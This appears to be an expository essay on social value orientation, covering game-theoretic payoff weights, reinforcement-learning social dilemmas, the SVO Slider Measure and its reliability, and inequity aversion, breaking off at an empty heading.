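# Social value orientation and engineered social preferences in AI agents

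## Social dilemmas and the weight given to other people's outcomes

In psychology, social value orientation (SVO) is how much a person values another's outcome relative to their own. *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations* (Van Lange, Otten and colleagues, 1997) defines it as a stable preference for certain patterns of outcomes for oneself and others. Prosocial people give positive weight to what others get, or to equality. Proself people care only about their own outcome (individualists) or about coming out ahead of the other person (competitors). The concept grew out of laboratory games in the 1960s and 1970s. AI researchers have since turned it, along with related ideas from economics, into a parameter they can set in a machine.

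Researchers can set the weight an AI agent gives to others' outcomes in several ways. If the agent learns by trial and error, they change the reward it learns from. If it is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write more of it, they can put an instruction in the prompt, train the model further, or alter its internal activity while it runs. They usually test the agent in a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all act that way.

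### The prisoner's dilemma and its larger relatives

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players, say Ann and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows a common set of payoffs, Ann's first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
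| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So she does better by defecting whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

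Ann has two incentives to defect. Greed is the 2 points she gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the 1 point she loses if she cooperates with a defector. I separate them because they disappear at different levels of concern for Ben.

Larger groups face the same problem in two main forms. In a public goods dilemma, each person must give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares. Farmers who maintain an irrigation system face one every year, since a farmer who stays at home still gets the water. In a commons dilemma, also called a common-pool dilemma, each person gains by taking from a shared stock that will be destroyed if people take too much, as when boats fish a local fishery. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) mentions smaller, everyday versions, such as couples deciding who does the dishes and colleagues deciding how well to prepare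 for a meeting.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) define a social dilemma for games with many players. Each player must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and better than when they cooperate and everyone else defects. Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be fear, greed or both. This fairly broad definition includes Chicken, where the only motive is greed (each player would like to defect on a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result for both), and Stag Hunt, where the only motive is fear that the other player will not cooperate.

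### Given and effective payoffs

The case for defecting assumes that Ann cares only about her own payoff. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut dropped this assumption in their 1978 interdependence theory. They distinguished the given payoffs, which the rules of a game assign, from the effective payoffs, which result when a player's social preference reshapes the given ones. According to the theory, the effective payoffs better predict what people do. Van Lange and colleagues give the example of two people who want to go to the cinema together but like different films. Their tastes determine the given payoffs. Each may then take the other's enjoyment into account, and the resulting effective payoffs determine whether someone gives way. People can make this adjustment out of habit, without deliberate thought.

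Giving weight to the other player's payoff can change which choice is best in a social dilemma. *Social Propensities* (MacCoun and Polcz, 2017) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 8 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and a lone defector gets 12 while the cooperator gets nothing. If each player values an outcome at the sum of both payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 16 to each, a split result 12, and mutual defection 8. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so the players are in effect playing a different game, even though the rules and points are unchanged.

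### One weight, worked through

Adding the two payoffs together counts the other person exactly as much as oneself. Most people presumably fall somewhere short of that, so a more general form is useful:

utility = own payoff + *a* × the other's payoff

The number *a* is the weight on others. At *a* = 0 the player is selfish, at *a* = 1 the two payoffs count equally, and at *a* = −1 the player wants only to be ahead. In Ann's case the effective payoffs are these:

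| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3 + 3*a* | 5*a* |
| **Ann defects** | 5 | 1 + *a* |

If Ben cooperates, cooperating is worth at least as much to Ann as defecting when 3 + 3*a* ≥ 5, which means *a* ≥ 2/3. If Ben defects, the condition is 5*a* ≥ 1 + *a*, or *a* ≥ 1/4. Each threshold is the number of points Ann gives up for each point Ben gains. By cooperating with a cooperator, she gives up 2 points and raises Ben's payoff from 0 to 3. By cooperating with a defector, she gives up 1 point and raises his payoff from 1 to 5. Ann therefore needs less altruism to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the general thresholds, which are (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector, where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation,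 P for mutual defection and S for being exploited.

If Ann and Ben give each other's payoffs the same weight *a*, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma when *a* is below 1/4. At *a* = 0.1, for instance, if Ben cooperates, Ann values cooperating at 3.3 and defecting at 5. If he defects, she values cooperating at 0.5 and defecting at 1.1. She therefore defects either way, despite her concern for Ben. She also defects if the weight is negative.

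When *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3, the game becomes Chicken. At *a* = 0.5, Ann does better by defecting against a cooperator (5 against 4.5) and by cooperating with a defector (2.5 against 1.5), so she still has the greed motive to defect but not the fear motive. In two of the equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects. In the third, each player cooperates at random with probability (4*a* − 1)/(1 + *a*), which is 2/3 at *a* = 0.5. Moderate altruism on both sides therefore does not reliably bring about mutual cooperation, and one likely result is that one player gets 5 and the other nothing.

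At weights above 2/3, cooperating is the better choice against either move. The effective payoffs then form a harmony game, the term that *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) uses when cooperating is also the selfish choice. The given payoffs still pose a dilemma. If Ann has a weight of 0.8 and Ben has a weight of 0, she cooperates, he defects, and she gets 0 points to his 5.

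Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, studied what this exposure does in a population. They simulated 10,000 players who knew one another's weights and played the equilibrium of their effective payoffs, but reproduced according to their given payoffs. (They put a weight of 1 − δ on oneself and δ on the other, so the thresholds for the payoffs above become 1/5 and 2/5 on their scale.) With the other payoffs fixed at 5, 1 and 0, selfish defectors took over when the reward for mutual cooperation was below 4. Above 4, cooperation evolved, because cooperating with a cooperator then takes a lower weight than cooperating with a defector. At a reward of 4.5, for example, a weight of 1/9 is enough to cooperate with a cooperator, while cooperating with a defector still takes 1/4. A player whose weight is between the two cooperates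 with cooperators and defects on defectors, as in a Stag Hunt, and such players can keep selfish ones from taking over. The result depends on all players being able to see one another's weights, which Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge is often not the case.

Hashidate considers the case without it, where Ann must rely on *q*, the probability she gives to Ben's cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weight she must give Ben's payoff in order to cooperate is (1 + *q*)/(4 − *q*). This is 1/4 if she is sure he will defect, 2/3 if she is sure he will cooperate, and 3/7 if she thinks both equally likely. Two players with the same weight can therefore act differently because they expect different things. The effect is stronger where fear exceeds greed. In Hashidate's example with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −2, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria, for the same payoffs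 and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are. Which one a group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other.

The thresholds also move with the payoffs. In MacCoun and Polcz's game both are exactly 1/2, so the Chicken range disappears. There is some evidence that people respond to such changes. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, whose 2016 experiment Hashidate discusses, kept the other payoffs at 7, 2 and 1 and raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4, 5 and 6. By the formula, the weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator falls from 2 to 1, then 1/2, then 1/5. Cooperation rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. A fixed spread of weights across people would produce a rise, but so could people simply returning the cooperation they expect.

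Altruism can also be modeled without a weighted sum. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) combines altruism with proportional fairness, and its thresholds are ratios of logarithms, so a value of 0.5 there does not mean the same thing as 0.5 in a weighted sum. A weighted sum also cannot represent a dislike of unequal outcomes as such, which requires a term that compares the two payoffs.

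### Learning agents, and two games with apples

Unlike Ann, the agents in most of the early AI experiments had no table from which to work out their best reply. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones.

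An extrinsic reward comes from the environment, such as a point for picking an apple, and an intrinsic reward is a term that the designer adds. In Kelley and Thibaut's terms, the extrinsic reward corresponds to the given payoff, and the sum of the two corresponds to the effective payoff. To make agents give weight to others' outcomes, a designer can add *a* times the other agents' rewards to each agent's own. The agent still has to learn by trial and error which actions lead to which rewards, and it may never find the cooperative policy even where that policy would earn it more reward.

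Two games recur in this work. Both are gridworlds, which are simple video games played on a grid of squares. Hughes and colleagues ran them with five agents, each of which saw only a 15-by-15 window of squares. An apple is worth 1 point in both games.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma. Apples grow in a field fed by a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly the apples grow back. Above a certain level, none grow. Each round starts just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent can't pick apples while at the river. Each agent does best by picking apples while others clean, but if all five try to do this, none of them gets any apples.

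Harvest is a commons dilemma in which an apple grows back only if there are other apples nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 5% with three or more apples within two squares, 2% with two, and 0.5% with one. With none, nothing grows back for the rest of the 1,000-step round. An agent that strips a patch gets its points at once, while the whole group bears the loss later. Cooperating means leaving apples alone, which is a different skill from going out to clean a river.

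In both games, agents can also fine one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from its target.

Cooperation in games like these is a long series of actions rather than a single move, so it is not obvious that the games are social dilemmas. Hughes and colleagues tested whether they are. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where apples were sparse, which forced those agents to cooperate. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean, which forced them to free-ride, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cooperation. After training the agents, they compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators changed. Both games met their definition of a social dilemma.

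### Objective, behaviour and motive

When someone says that an agent has a prosocial disposition, the word can mean at least three things, and they can come apart.

The objective is what the designer trains the agent on or tells it to do. For a learning agent, this is the reward, including any intrinsic term. For a language model, it may be the target of further training or a sentence in the prompt. Behaviour is what the agent does, such as how often it cooperates or how much waste it clears. A motive is a goal that guides the agent's choices across situations, including ones it was not trained or prompted for.

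The field's usual language blurs the line between an agent's training objective and its motive. Hughes and colleagues, for example, call maximising long-run payoff each agent's "goal". That describes the training procedure exactly, but it doesn't imply that the trained network has anything like a concern for reward, whether its own or other agents'. An agent trained in Cleanup with a heavy weight on others' rewards might come to value their apples, or it might equally learn to fire the cleaning beam whenever waste comes into view. The two would be hard to tell apart in Cleanup.

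Behaviour is an equally poor guide to motive. If Ann defects, she may be selfish and want the 5 points, or competitive and want to beat Ben. She may also be fairly generous, giving Ben's points a weight of 0.5, and defect because she expects him to cooperate. In Harvest, an agent that leaves the last apples in a patch may be giving weight to the others' outcomes, protecting its own later harvest, or avoiding a 50-point fine.

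Psychologists faced this problem with people long before it arose with learning agents. Van Lange and colleagues point out that we can directly observe only how people act towards each other, not their motives, which is partly why the field stopped relying on games like the prisoner's dilemma to classify people. Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet (2010), in *Who volunteers in psychology experiments?*, explain that researchers designed a separate measure, a series of simple choices about dividing points, to distinguish goals that lead to the same move in a game. They still treat orientation as probabilistic, so a prosocial person is more likely than others to approach a new partner cooperatively, but the situation can also affect what they do.

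Unlike a psychologist studying a person, the designer of an AI agent knows its objective, having written it. Setting the weight changes that objective by construction, but researchers have to measure whether it changes behaviour. The arithmetic above shows that it might not, because the weight may fall below a threshold or the agent may never learn the policy that the weight would favour. It is harder to tell whether the weight also changes the agent's motive, which researchers can only investigate by putting the agent in situations its designer did not prepare it for. Designers need to know this if they want the agent to keep considering other people in untested situations, but not if they only want clean rivers in Cleanup.

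## Measuring social value orientation in people and what the score predicts

People can make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma from different motives, so psychologists needed choices in which nobody has to guess what the other person will do.

### Choices without a second player

In 1968, David Messick and Charles McClintock gave researchers decomposed games, which split some prisoner's dilemmas into two separate decisions. MacCoun and Polcz's game, with its payoffs of 12, 8, 4 and 0, can be split this way. Each player chooses between giving the other 8 points and keeping 4. Two givers get 8 each, two keepers get 4 each, and a keeper paired with a giver gets 12 while the giver gets 0. The game is the same, but each player can now see what their own decision does, whatever the other decides. A researcher can then leave out the second decision and have one person choose between amounts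 for themselves and someone else.

Since then researchers have mostly used three measures of this kind, which *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) compares. Wim Liebrand's ring measure of 1984 has 24 choices between two options, such as 100 points for oneself and 80 for the other person, or 60 for oneself and none for the other person. The options lie around a circle on a graph of one's own payoff against the other person's. A respondent's choices add up to an arrow on this graph, and the angle of the arrow is the score.

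The triple-dominance measure, which Van Lange, Otten and colleagues described in 1997, has nine items with three options each. In one item, the options are 500 points for each person, 560 for oneself and 300 for the other, or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other. The first option gives equal amounts and the largest total, the second gives the most to oneself, and the third gives the biggest lead over the other person. Someone who picks the same type of option in at least six items is classified as a prosocial, an individualist or a competitor, respectively, and anyone else is left unclassified.

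The triple-dominance measure sorts people into types but does not show how strongly they hold their orientation. It also does not distinguish prosocial people who want equality from those who want the largest total, since both choose 500 each. The ring measure gives a finer score, but respondents often answer it inconsistently.

### The Slider Measure, with an example

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the SVO Slider Measure to deal with these problems. The measure is based on four ways of dividing points between oneself and another person. An altruist would pick 50 and 100 (own payoff first), a prosocial person 85 and 85, an individualist 100 and 50, and a competitor 85 and 15. Six straight lines connect these divisions in pairs on a graph, and each line is one item. The respondent marks their preferred division on each line, either on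 paper or with an on-screen slider.

The table gives the two ends of each line. The fourth column shows how many points the respondent gives up for each extra point the other person gets. The last column shows the choices of an imaginary respondent, Clara.

| Item | End with less for the other | End with more for the other | Cost per point given | Clara's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 0 | 85, 85 |
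| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | −0.43 (both gain) | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 85, 85 | 50, 100 | 2.33 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 | 0.41 | 68, 58 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 1 | 81, 69 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 0.43 | 93, 68 |

The score is an angle:

slider angle = arctan [ (average given to the other − 50) / (average kept for oneself − 50) ]

Clara keeps 512 points in total, an average of 85.33, and gives 415, an average of 69.17. Subtracting 50 from each average leaves 35.33 and 19.17, so that the angle is measured from the centre of the circle on which the four points lie. Dividing 19.17 by 35.33 gives 0.542, which is the tangent of 28.5 degrees.

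Murphy and colleagues calculated the scores of people who each pursue a single fixed goal. An altruist who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61.39 degrees. A competitor who always maximises their lead over the other person scores −16.26. An individualist can score anywhere between −7.82 and 7.82, because item 1 pays them 85 wherever they mark the line. Someone who wants the largest total can score anywhere between 37.09 and 52.91, because the two payoffs on item 5 add up to 150 at every point.

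The boundaries between types lie halfway between neighbouring scores. Anyone above 57.15, the midpoint of 61.39 and 52.91, counts as an altruist. Prosocials score between 22.45 (the midpoint of 37.09 and 7.82) and 57.15, individualists between −12.04 and 22.45, and competitors below −12.04. Clara is therefore narrowly a prosocial. Because the types throw away most of the detail in the score, Murphy and colleagues advise using them only to compare results with older studies.

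### From a weight to an angle

The social value orientation angle rises with generosity, but it is only loosely related to *a*, the weight on others in the utility "own payoff + *a* × the other's payoff". The six items are enough to show why.

Along any one line, each extra point for the other person takes the same number of points from the chooser. A chooser who puts a fixed weight on the other person's points therefore goes to the generous end if the weight is above that number and to the other end if it is below. Only a chooser whose weight exactly equals that number would be content to stop in between. For example, a person with a weight of 0.3 gives when doing so takes nothing from them or benefits both, so they choose 85 and 85 on item 1 and 100 and 50 on item 2. On the other four items, each point given takes at least 0.41 of their own, so they choose the less generous end. Their averages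 are 92.5 for themselves and 55.83 for the other person, and the angle is arctan(5.83/42.5), or 7.82 degrees.

A weight of 0.1 leads to the same six choices and the same score. So does a weight of 0.4. At 0.5 the person switches on items 4 and 6, which lowers their own average to 84.17 and raises the other's to 75.83, for an angle of 37.09. Nothing more changes until the weight passes 1, when item 5 switches. Item 3 switches at 7/3. Working through all the switching points gives the full list:

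| Weight on the other (*a*) | Slider angle | Type |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.43 | −16.26 | competitor |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.82 | individualist |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.82 | individualist |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.61 | prosocial |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.09 | prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.91 | prosocial |
| above 2.33 | 61.39 | altruist |

A consistent chooser who puts a fixed weight on the other person's payoff can thus get only seven scores, and one of those requires a weight in the narrow range between 7/17 and 3/7. Whether such a person is classified as individualist or prosocial depends on whether they would give up about 0.42 points to give someone else one point.

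The tangent of a person's slider angle is not their weight. The tangent of 7.82 degrees is 0.14, but a person with that angle could have any weight from 0 to 0.41. The tangent of 61.39 degrees is 1.83, which is outside the range of weights that produce that angle. This matters when building an agent to match people. The average angle in a large Dutch sample was 28.4 degrees, which has a tangent of 0.54, but an agent with a weight of 0.54 would score 37.09 degrees on the measure.

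Because the score moves in coarse steps, people with the same score may also play differently. Ann needed a weight above 1/4 to cooperate with a defector and above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator. People with weights of 0.1 and 0.35 both score 7.82, but only the second would cooperate with someone they expected to defect. Weights of 0.5 and 0.9 both give 37.09, but only a person with the second would cooperate with someone they expected to cooperate. The slider angle would therefore predict moves imperfectly even if everyone had a fixed weight and answered without error.

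People don't always put a fixed weight on the other person's payoff, as Clara's choice on item 6 shows. She stopped about halfway, at 93 points for herself and 68 for the other person. She was willing to give up 0.43 of a point for each of the other's first 18 points, but not for each of the next 17. Her concern for the other person apparently shrinks as the gap between them closes, which fits someone who cares partly about equality. Respondents can also stop halfway because they are unsure or because the middle looks like a reasonable compromise. Choices like these make the slider angle a nearly continuous score in practice.

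### Joint gain or equality

Someone who always picks the most equal division available scores 37.48 on the six items. Someone who wants the largest total, and breaks the tie on item 5 in their own favour, scores 37.09. The main score can't separate them, so Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items that can.

Each of the nine lines crosses the diagonal on which both people get the same amount, and on six of them the largest total is at one end. Item 7, for example, runs from 100 and 50 to 70 and 100. Someone who wants equality stops near 81 each, for a total of about 162. Someone who wants the largest total goes to 70 and 100, which adds up to 170, and accepts getting 30 points less than the other person. (On the remaining three lines the total is constant, so they can reveal a taste for equality but not a taste for joint gain.)

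Murphy and colleagues scored the items by measuring how far a person's choices were from the equal divisions and from the largest combined payoffs. They divided the first distance by the sum of the two, giving an index from 0 for pure equality to 1 for pure joint gain.

The paper reports this index for 79 people who made consistently prosocial choices. The most common pattern was pure joint gain, at 29%, but many people fell between joint gain and equality. The paper puts 54% of the group closer to equality and 45% closer to joint gain, but this conflicts with its median index of 0.571, which would put more than half on the joint-gain side. The figures support little more than a roughly even split. Either way, a single weight on the other person's payoff would misdescribe many prosocial people.

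### How stable the score is

If social value orientation is a trait, people should score about the same when they take the measure again. Murphy and colleagues recruited 56 people for three sessions a week apart. Participants completed the triple-dominance and ring measures in the first session, the slider and triple-dominance measures in the second, and the ring and slider measures in the third. In each session, the researchers drew four people by lottery and carried out one of their decisions, paying half a Swiss franc per point.

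Among the 46 people who took the slider twice, the two scores correlated at 0.915, compared with 0.599 among the 44 people who took the ring measure twice. The comparison slightly favors the slider, because its sessions were one week apart and the ring sessions were two, but the difference is still large. Only 55% of participants gave internally consistent answers on the ring measure, whereas 98% ranked the four types of division consistently on the slider. The slider assigned 89% of people the same orientation type in both sessions, compared with 70% for the triple-dominance measure and 68% for the ring.

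Averaged over all the measures and sessions, about 59% of the participants were prosocial and 35% were individualists. Competitors and unclassifiable people made up 3% to 4% each. The most common slider score was 7.82, which an individualist gets by giving the other person 85 points on item 1, where doing so doesn't reduce the individualist's own points.

Other studies have found reliability below 0.915, and de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) list several in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*. Ackermann and Murphy found 0.72 among 124 people tested about an hour apart, and Höglinger and Wehrli found 0.79 over a week among 872. Reyna and colleagues, studying Argentine students, found 0.75 when the choices were hypothetical but only 0.35, among 62 people, when real money was at stake. The 0.35 is hard to reconcile with the Swiss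 result, which also involved money, and the sample is small. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021) ran the first test over a longer gap and found 0.60 over three months among 86 students.

De Matos Fernandes and colleagues then ran a much larger test, giving the slider to 495 people from a representative Dutch panel every month from January to June 2021. The choices were hypothetical. Scores from consecutive months correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, and scores from January and June correlated at 0.66. Among the 230 people who took part in all six waves, the intra-class correlation was 0.78, which means that about 78% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people and the rest from changes within a person. The researchers had first dropped about 14% of the responses as inconsistent. A stricter filter raised the intra-class correlation to 0.90 but left only 103 people.

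People's scores changed by an average of 3.4 to 5.0 degrees from one month to the next, and about 12% of people changed type. Those near the boundary of 22.45 degrees switched most often, as one would expect if small changes in an underlying score move people across an arbitrary cutoff. Scores became steadier over the six months, possibly because some respondents settled on a view or remembered their earlier answers.

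The Dutch sample was somewhat more prosocial than the Swiss one. Between 67% and 76% of respondents were prosocial or altruistic, depending on the month, and no wave had more than one competitor. Most people chose 100 and 50 on item 2 and stayed close to 85 and 85 on item 3, so most of the differences between respondents came from items 4, 5 and 6. Scores clustered around 8 and 35 degrees. Clara's score is close to the mean of 28.4, where there were fewer people.

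### Cooperation in games

Psychologists measure social value orientation mainly because it should predict how people act in a real conflict of interest. Murphy and colleagues tested this on a separate group of 100 people, who took the Slider Measure and then played a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma, again with a lottery for real money. People with higher angles cooperated more often, with a correlation of 0.239.

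That is close to what earlier work with other measures had found. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between orientation and cooperation. The correlation was lower when researchers paid participants according to the outcome (0.23) than when they didn't (0.39). This may be because people with prosocial scores like to appear generous when it is free, though other differences between the paid and unpaid studies could also explain the gap. Orientation also predicted behaviour slightly better in games where people give to a common pool (0.29) than in games where they take from one (0.22). Balliet and colleagues had expected a stronger relation in games played only once, where players have no later rounds to consider, but did not find it.

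Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, gathered 770 studies of 51 personality traits and six kinds of economic game. Social value orientation had the strongest correlation with prosocial behaviour, at 0.26 across 248 samples and 42,779 people. Guilt proneness came next at 0.22. Honesty-humility, a broad trait covering fairness and sincerity, had a correlation of 0.20.

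The results differed between games in a way that supports the idea behind the measure. The correlation was 0.28 in social dilemmas, from 182 samples, and 0.32 in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it, and neither gets anything if it is rejected. Orientation predicted what proposers offered (0.24) but was unrelated to whether responders accepted (−0.03). A responder has no chance to exploit anyone, so concern for the other's outcome should have little effect on the decision. Among social dilemmas, the relation was stronger in games with a sharper conflict between individual and group interest.

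Thielmann and colleagues did not find the gap between paid and unpaid studies. They compared 169 samples with real stakes and 53 with hypothetical ones, controlling for game type, group size and repeated play. The later analysis is larger and better controlled, so it is probably more reliable on this point. But it pooled all the games, so it could have missed a difference confined to social dilemmas.

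They also warn that some of the correlation may come from the method, because researchers measure orientation by having people divide points and then check the score by having them divide points in a game. Item 5 of the slider is a dictator game, with 150 points to divide and a minimum of 50 for each person, so the 0.32 correlation for dictator games partly reflects people making the same choice twice. A prisoner's dilemma with a live opponent is less similar to the slider, and behaviour outside the laboratory is less similar still. Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocial people gave more to good causes, volunteered more and did more for the environment, which suggests that the score predicts more than how people divide points.

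The correlation also varies widely across studies around the average of 0.26. Thielmann and colleagues estimate that 95% of new studies would have a true correlation between about 0 and 0.53. A researcher could therefore run a sound experiment and find almost no relation, or one twice as strong as the average.

### What prosocial people expect of others

Ann's choice depends on what she expects the other person to do as well as on the weight she gives their payoff. If prosocial people also expect more cooperation from others, then part of the apparent effect of their concern for others comes from their expectations. Pletzer and colleagues set out to measure how large that part is.

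A meta-analysis pooled 33 studies, with 4,793 participants, that measured both people's social value orientation and how much cooperation they expected from a partner. Prosocials expected more cooperation than proselfs, by 0.405 standard deviations. There was some sign that studies with small effects were missing from the literature, and a standard correction for this lowered the difference to 0.300. Individualists and competitors did not differ in how much cooperation they expected, but this estimate is imprecise because few participants were competitors.

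Psychologists have three explanations for the link between people's social value orientation and how they expect others to behave. Kelley and Stahelski proposed in 1970 that people learn from experience. Competitive people provoke competition in everyone they meet and conclude that everyone is competitive, while cooperative people meet both kinds and learn that people vary. A second explanation is that everybody assumes others are like themselves, and a third adds that individualists assume this most strongly. Pletzer and colleagues could not decide between the three because the studies asked people what a partner would do, not what the partner wanted. Individualists and competitors both usually defect, so expecting a partner to defect doesn't show which type someone believes the partner to be.

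To see how much of the effect of orientation runs through expectations, Pletzer and colleagues combined three correlations. Orientation correlated with cooperation at 0.317, orientation with expectations at 0.207, and expectations with cooperation at 0.626. A statistical model then splits the first correlation in two. Comparing people with the same orientation, expectations predict cooperation with a coefficient of

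(0.626 − 0.207 × 0.317) / (1 − 0.207²) ≈ 0.585

and multiplying this by 0.207 gives 0.121. This is the part that goes by way of expectations, and the remaining 0.196 is direct. So about 38% of the relation between orientation and cooperation runs through beliefs about the partner.

The split assumes that orientation shapes expectations, which then shape cooperation. The same three correlations would fit equally well if the causation ran in other directions. People who have decided to cooperate might justify it by telling themselves that their partner will too. Pletzer and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation. In an earlier analysis of 104 studies, the correlation between expectations and cooperation was the same whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice, and experiments that raise people's expectations also raise cooperation. This is good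 evidence that expectations matter, but it gives less support to 0.121 as a measure of how much.

Proselfs, who supposedly care only about themselves or about winning, also tend to cooperate more when they expect their partner to cooperate. In the ten studies that allowed a comparison, expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.581 for proselfs and 0.684 for prosocials. The difference was not statistically significant, though ten studies may be too few to detect a real one. The strong correlation for proselfs is unexpected under the goal-expectation hypothesis, an older theory that cooperation requires both a wish for the joint good and the belief that the partner will cooperate. Under that theory, a selfish person who expects cooperation would exploit it.

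Across the studies, people who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate, which the formula with a fixed weight has trouble explaining. Ann's threshold is higher against a cooperator than against a defector, so expecting cooperation should make her less likely to cooperate. In MacCoun and Polcz's game, where the two thresholds are equal, her expectations should make no difference. Some people may have been returning the kindness they expected, and some may have defected because they disliked the thought of ending up with less than their partner. Neither motive appears in "own payoff + *a* × the other's payoff". An orientation score also misses them, because it records choices that don't involve expectations about what the other person will do.

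### One person's score

A correlation of 0.30 is small for predicting one person's choice on a single occasion. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in cooperation that the score accounts for, which is 9% at 0.30 and about 7% at 0.26.

Suppose that half of a group of people cooperate, and that half have high scores and half low ones. If the correlation between score and cooperation is 0.30, then 65 of every 100 high scorers will cooperate, compared with 35 of every 100 low scorers. Someone who guesses that high scorers cooperate and low scorers defect will be right 65% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from a coin toss but still wrong for about one person in three.

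When most people behave alike, knowing their scores may not improve predictions. Suppose that 70% of a group cooperate and the correlation between score and cooperation is 0.26. About 82% of high scorers and 58% of low scorers will then cooperate. Both figures are above half, so the best guess is that any individual will cooperate, whatever their score, and guesses made without the slider would be right just as often.

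A single score is also an imprecise measure of a person. In the Dutch panel, scores had a standard deviation of 13 degrees and a reliability of 0.78, which implies a typical error of about 6 degrees. Clara's score of 28.5 degrees is only 6 degrees above the boundary between prosocial and individualist, so a second test might well classify her as an individualist.

The score should be judged against how well behaviour in one economic game predicts behaviour in another, and Thielmann and colleagues note that this correlation is only about 0.40. A researcher who has watched someone play a dictator game for real money can therefore predict how they will act in a prisoner's dilemma only somewhat better than one who has seen them make six hypothetical choices. The score is much more useful for predicting how groups will behave, because individual errors tend to cancel out. In the example with a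 correlation of 0.30, a researcher comparing 100 high scorers with 100 low scorers can be fairly confident which group will cooperate more.

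## Inequity aversion as a reward term for learning agents

Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, explains why people cooperate more when they expect cooperation, which a fixed weight on the other person's payoff does not. It makes people reluctant both to exploit a cooperator, which would put them ahead, and to be exploited, which would put them behind. Economists published a formula for it in 1999, and researchers at DeepMind built it into the reward of learning agents in 2018.

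### The formula and its two parameters

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, write the utility of player i in a group of n players as

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is the player's own payoff and each sum runs over all the other players j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of the player, and α sets how much the player dislikes this (disadvantageous inequity). The second adds up how far the player is ahead of others, and β sets the dislike of that (advantageous inequity). Dividing by n − 1 stops the penalties from growing just because the group is larger.

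Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because experiments suggest that people mind earning less than someone else more than they mind earning more. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. A person who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At a β of 1, they would throw a dollar away just to shrink their lead, which seems implausible. Fehr and Schmidt think some people enjoy being ahead, which would mean a negative β, but leave them out because they would hardly affect the results of the experiments in question. They set no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 would give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

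With two players, the formula translates into the weight *a* from "own payoff + *a* × the other's payoff". Someone who is ahead has the utility (1 − β) × own payoff + β × the other's payoff, which is equivalent to a weight of β/(1 − β). Someone who is behind has a negative weight, −α/(1 + α). An inequity-averse person is therefore prosocial when ahead and competitive when behind.

The formula is piecewise linear, so it does not fit everyone. For example, it can't explain why Clara stopped partway along item 6 of the Slider Measure. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictator-game results also suggest a concern for others that shrinks as the payoff gap closes.

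### Ann and Ben again

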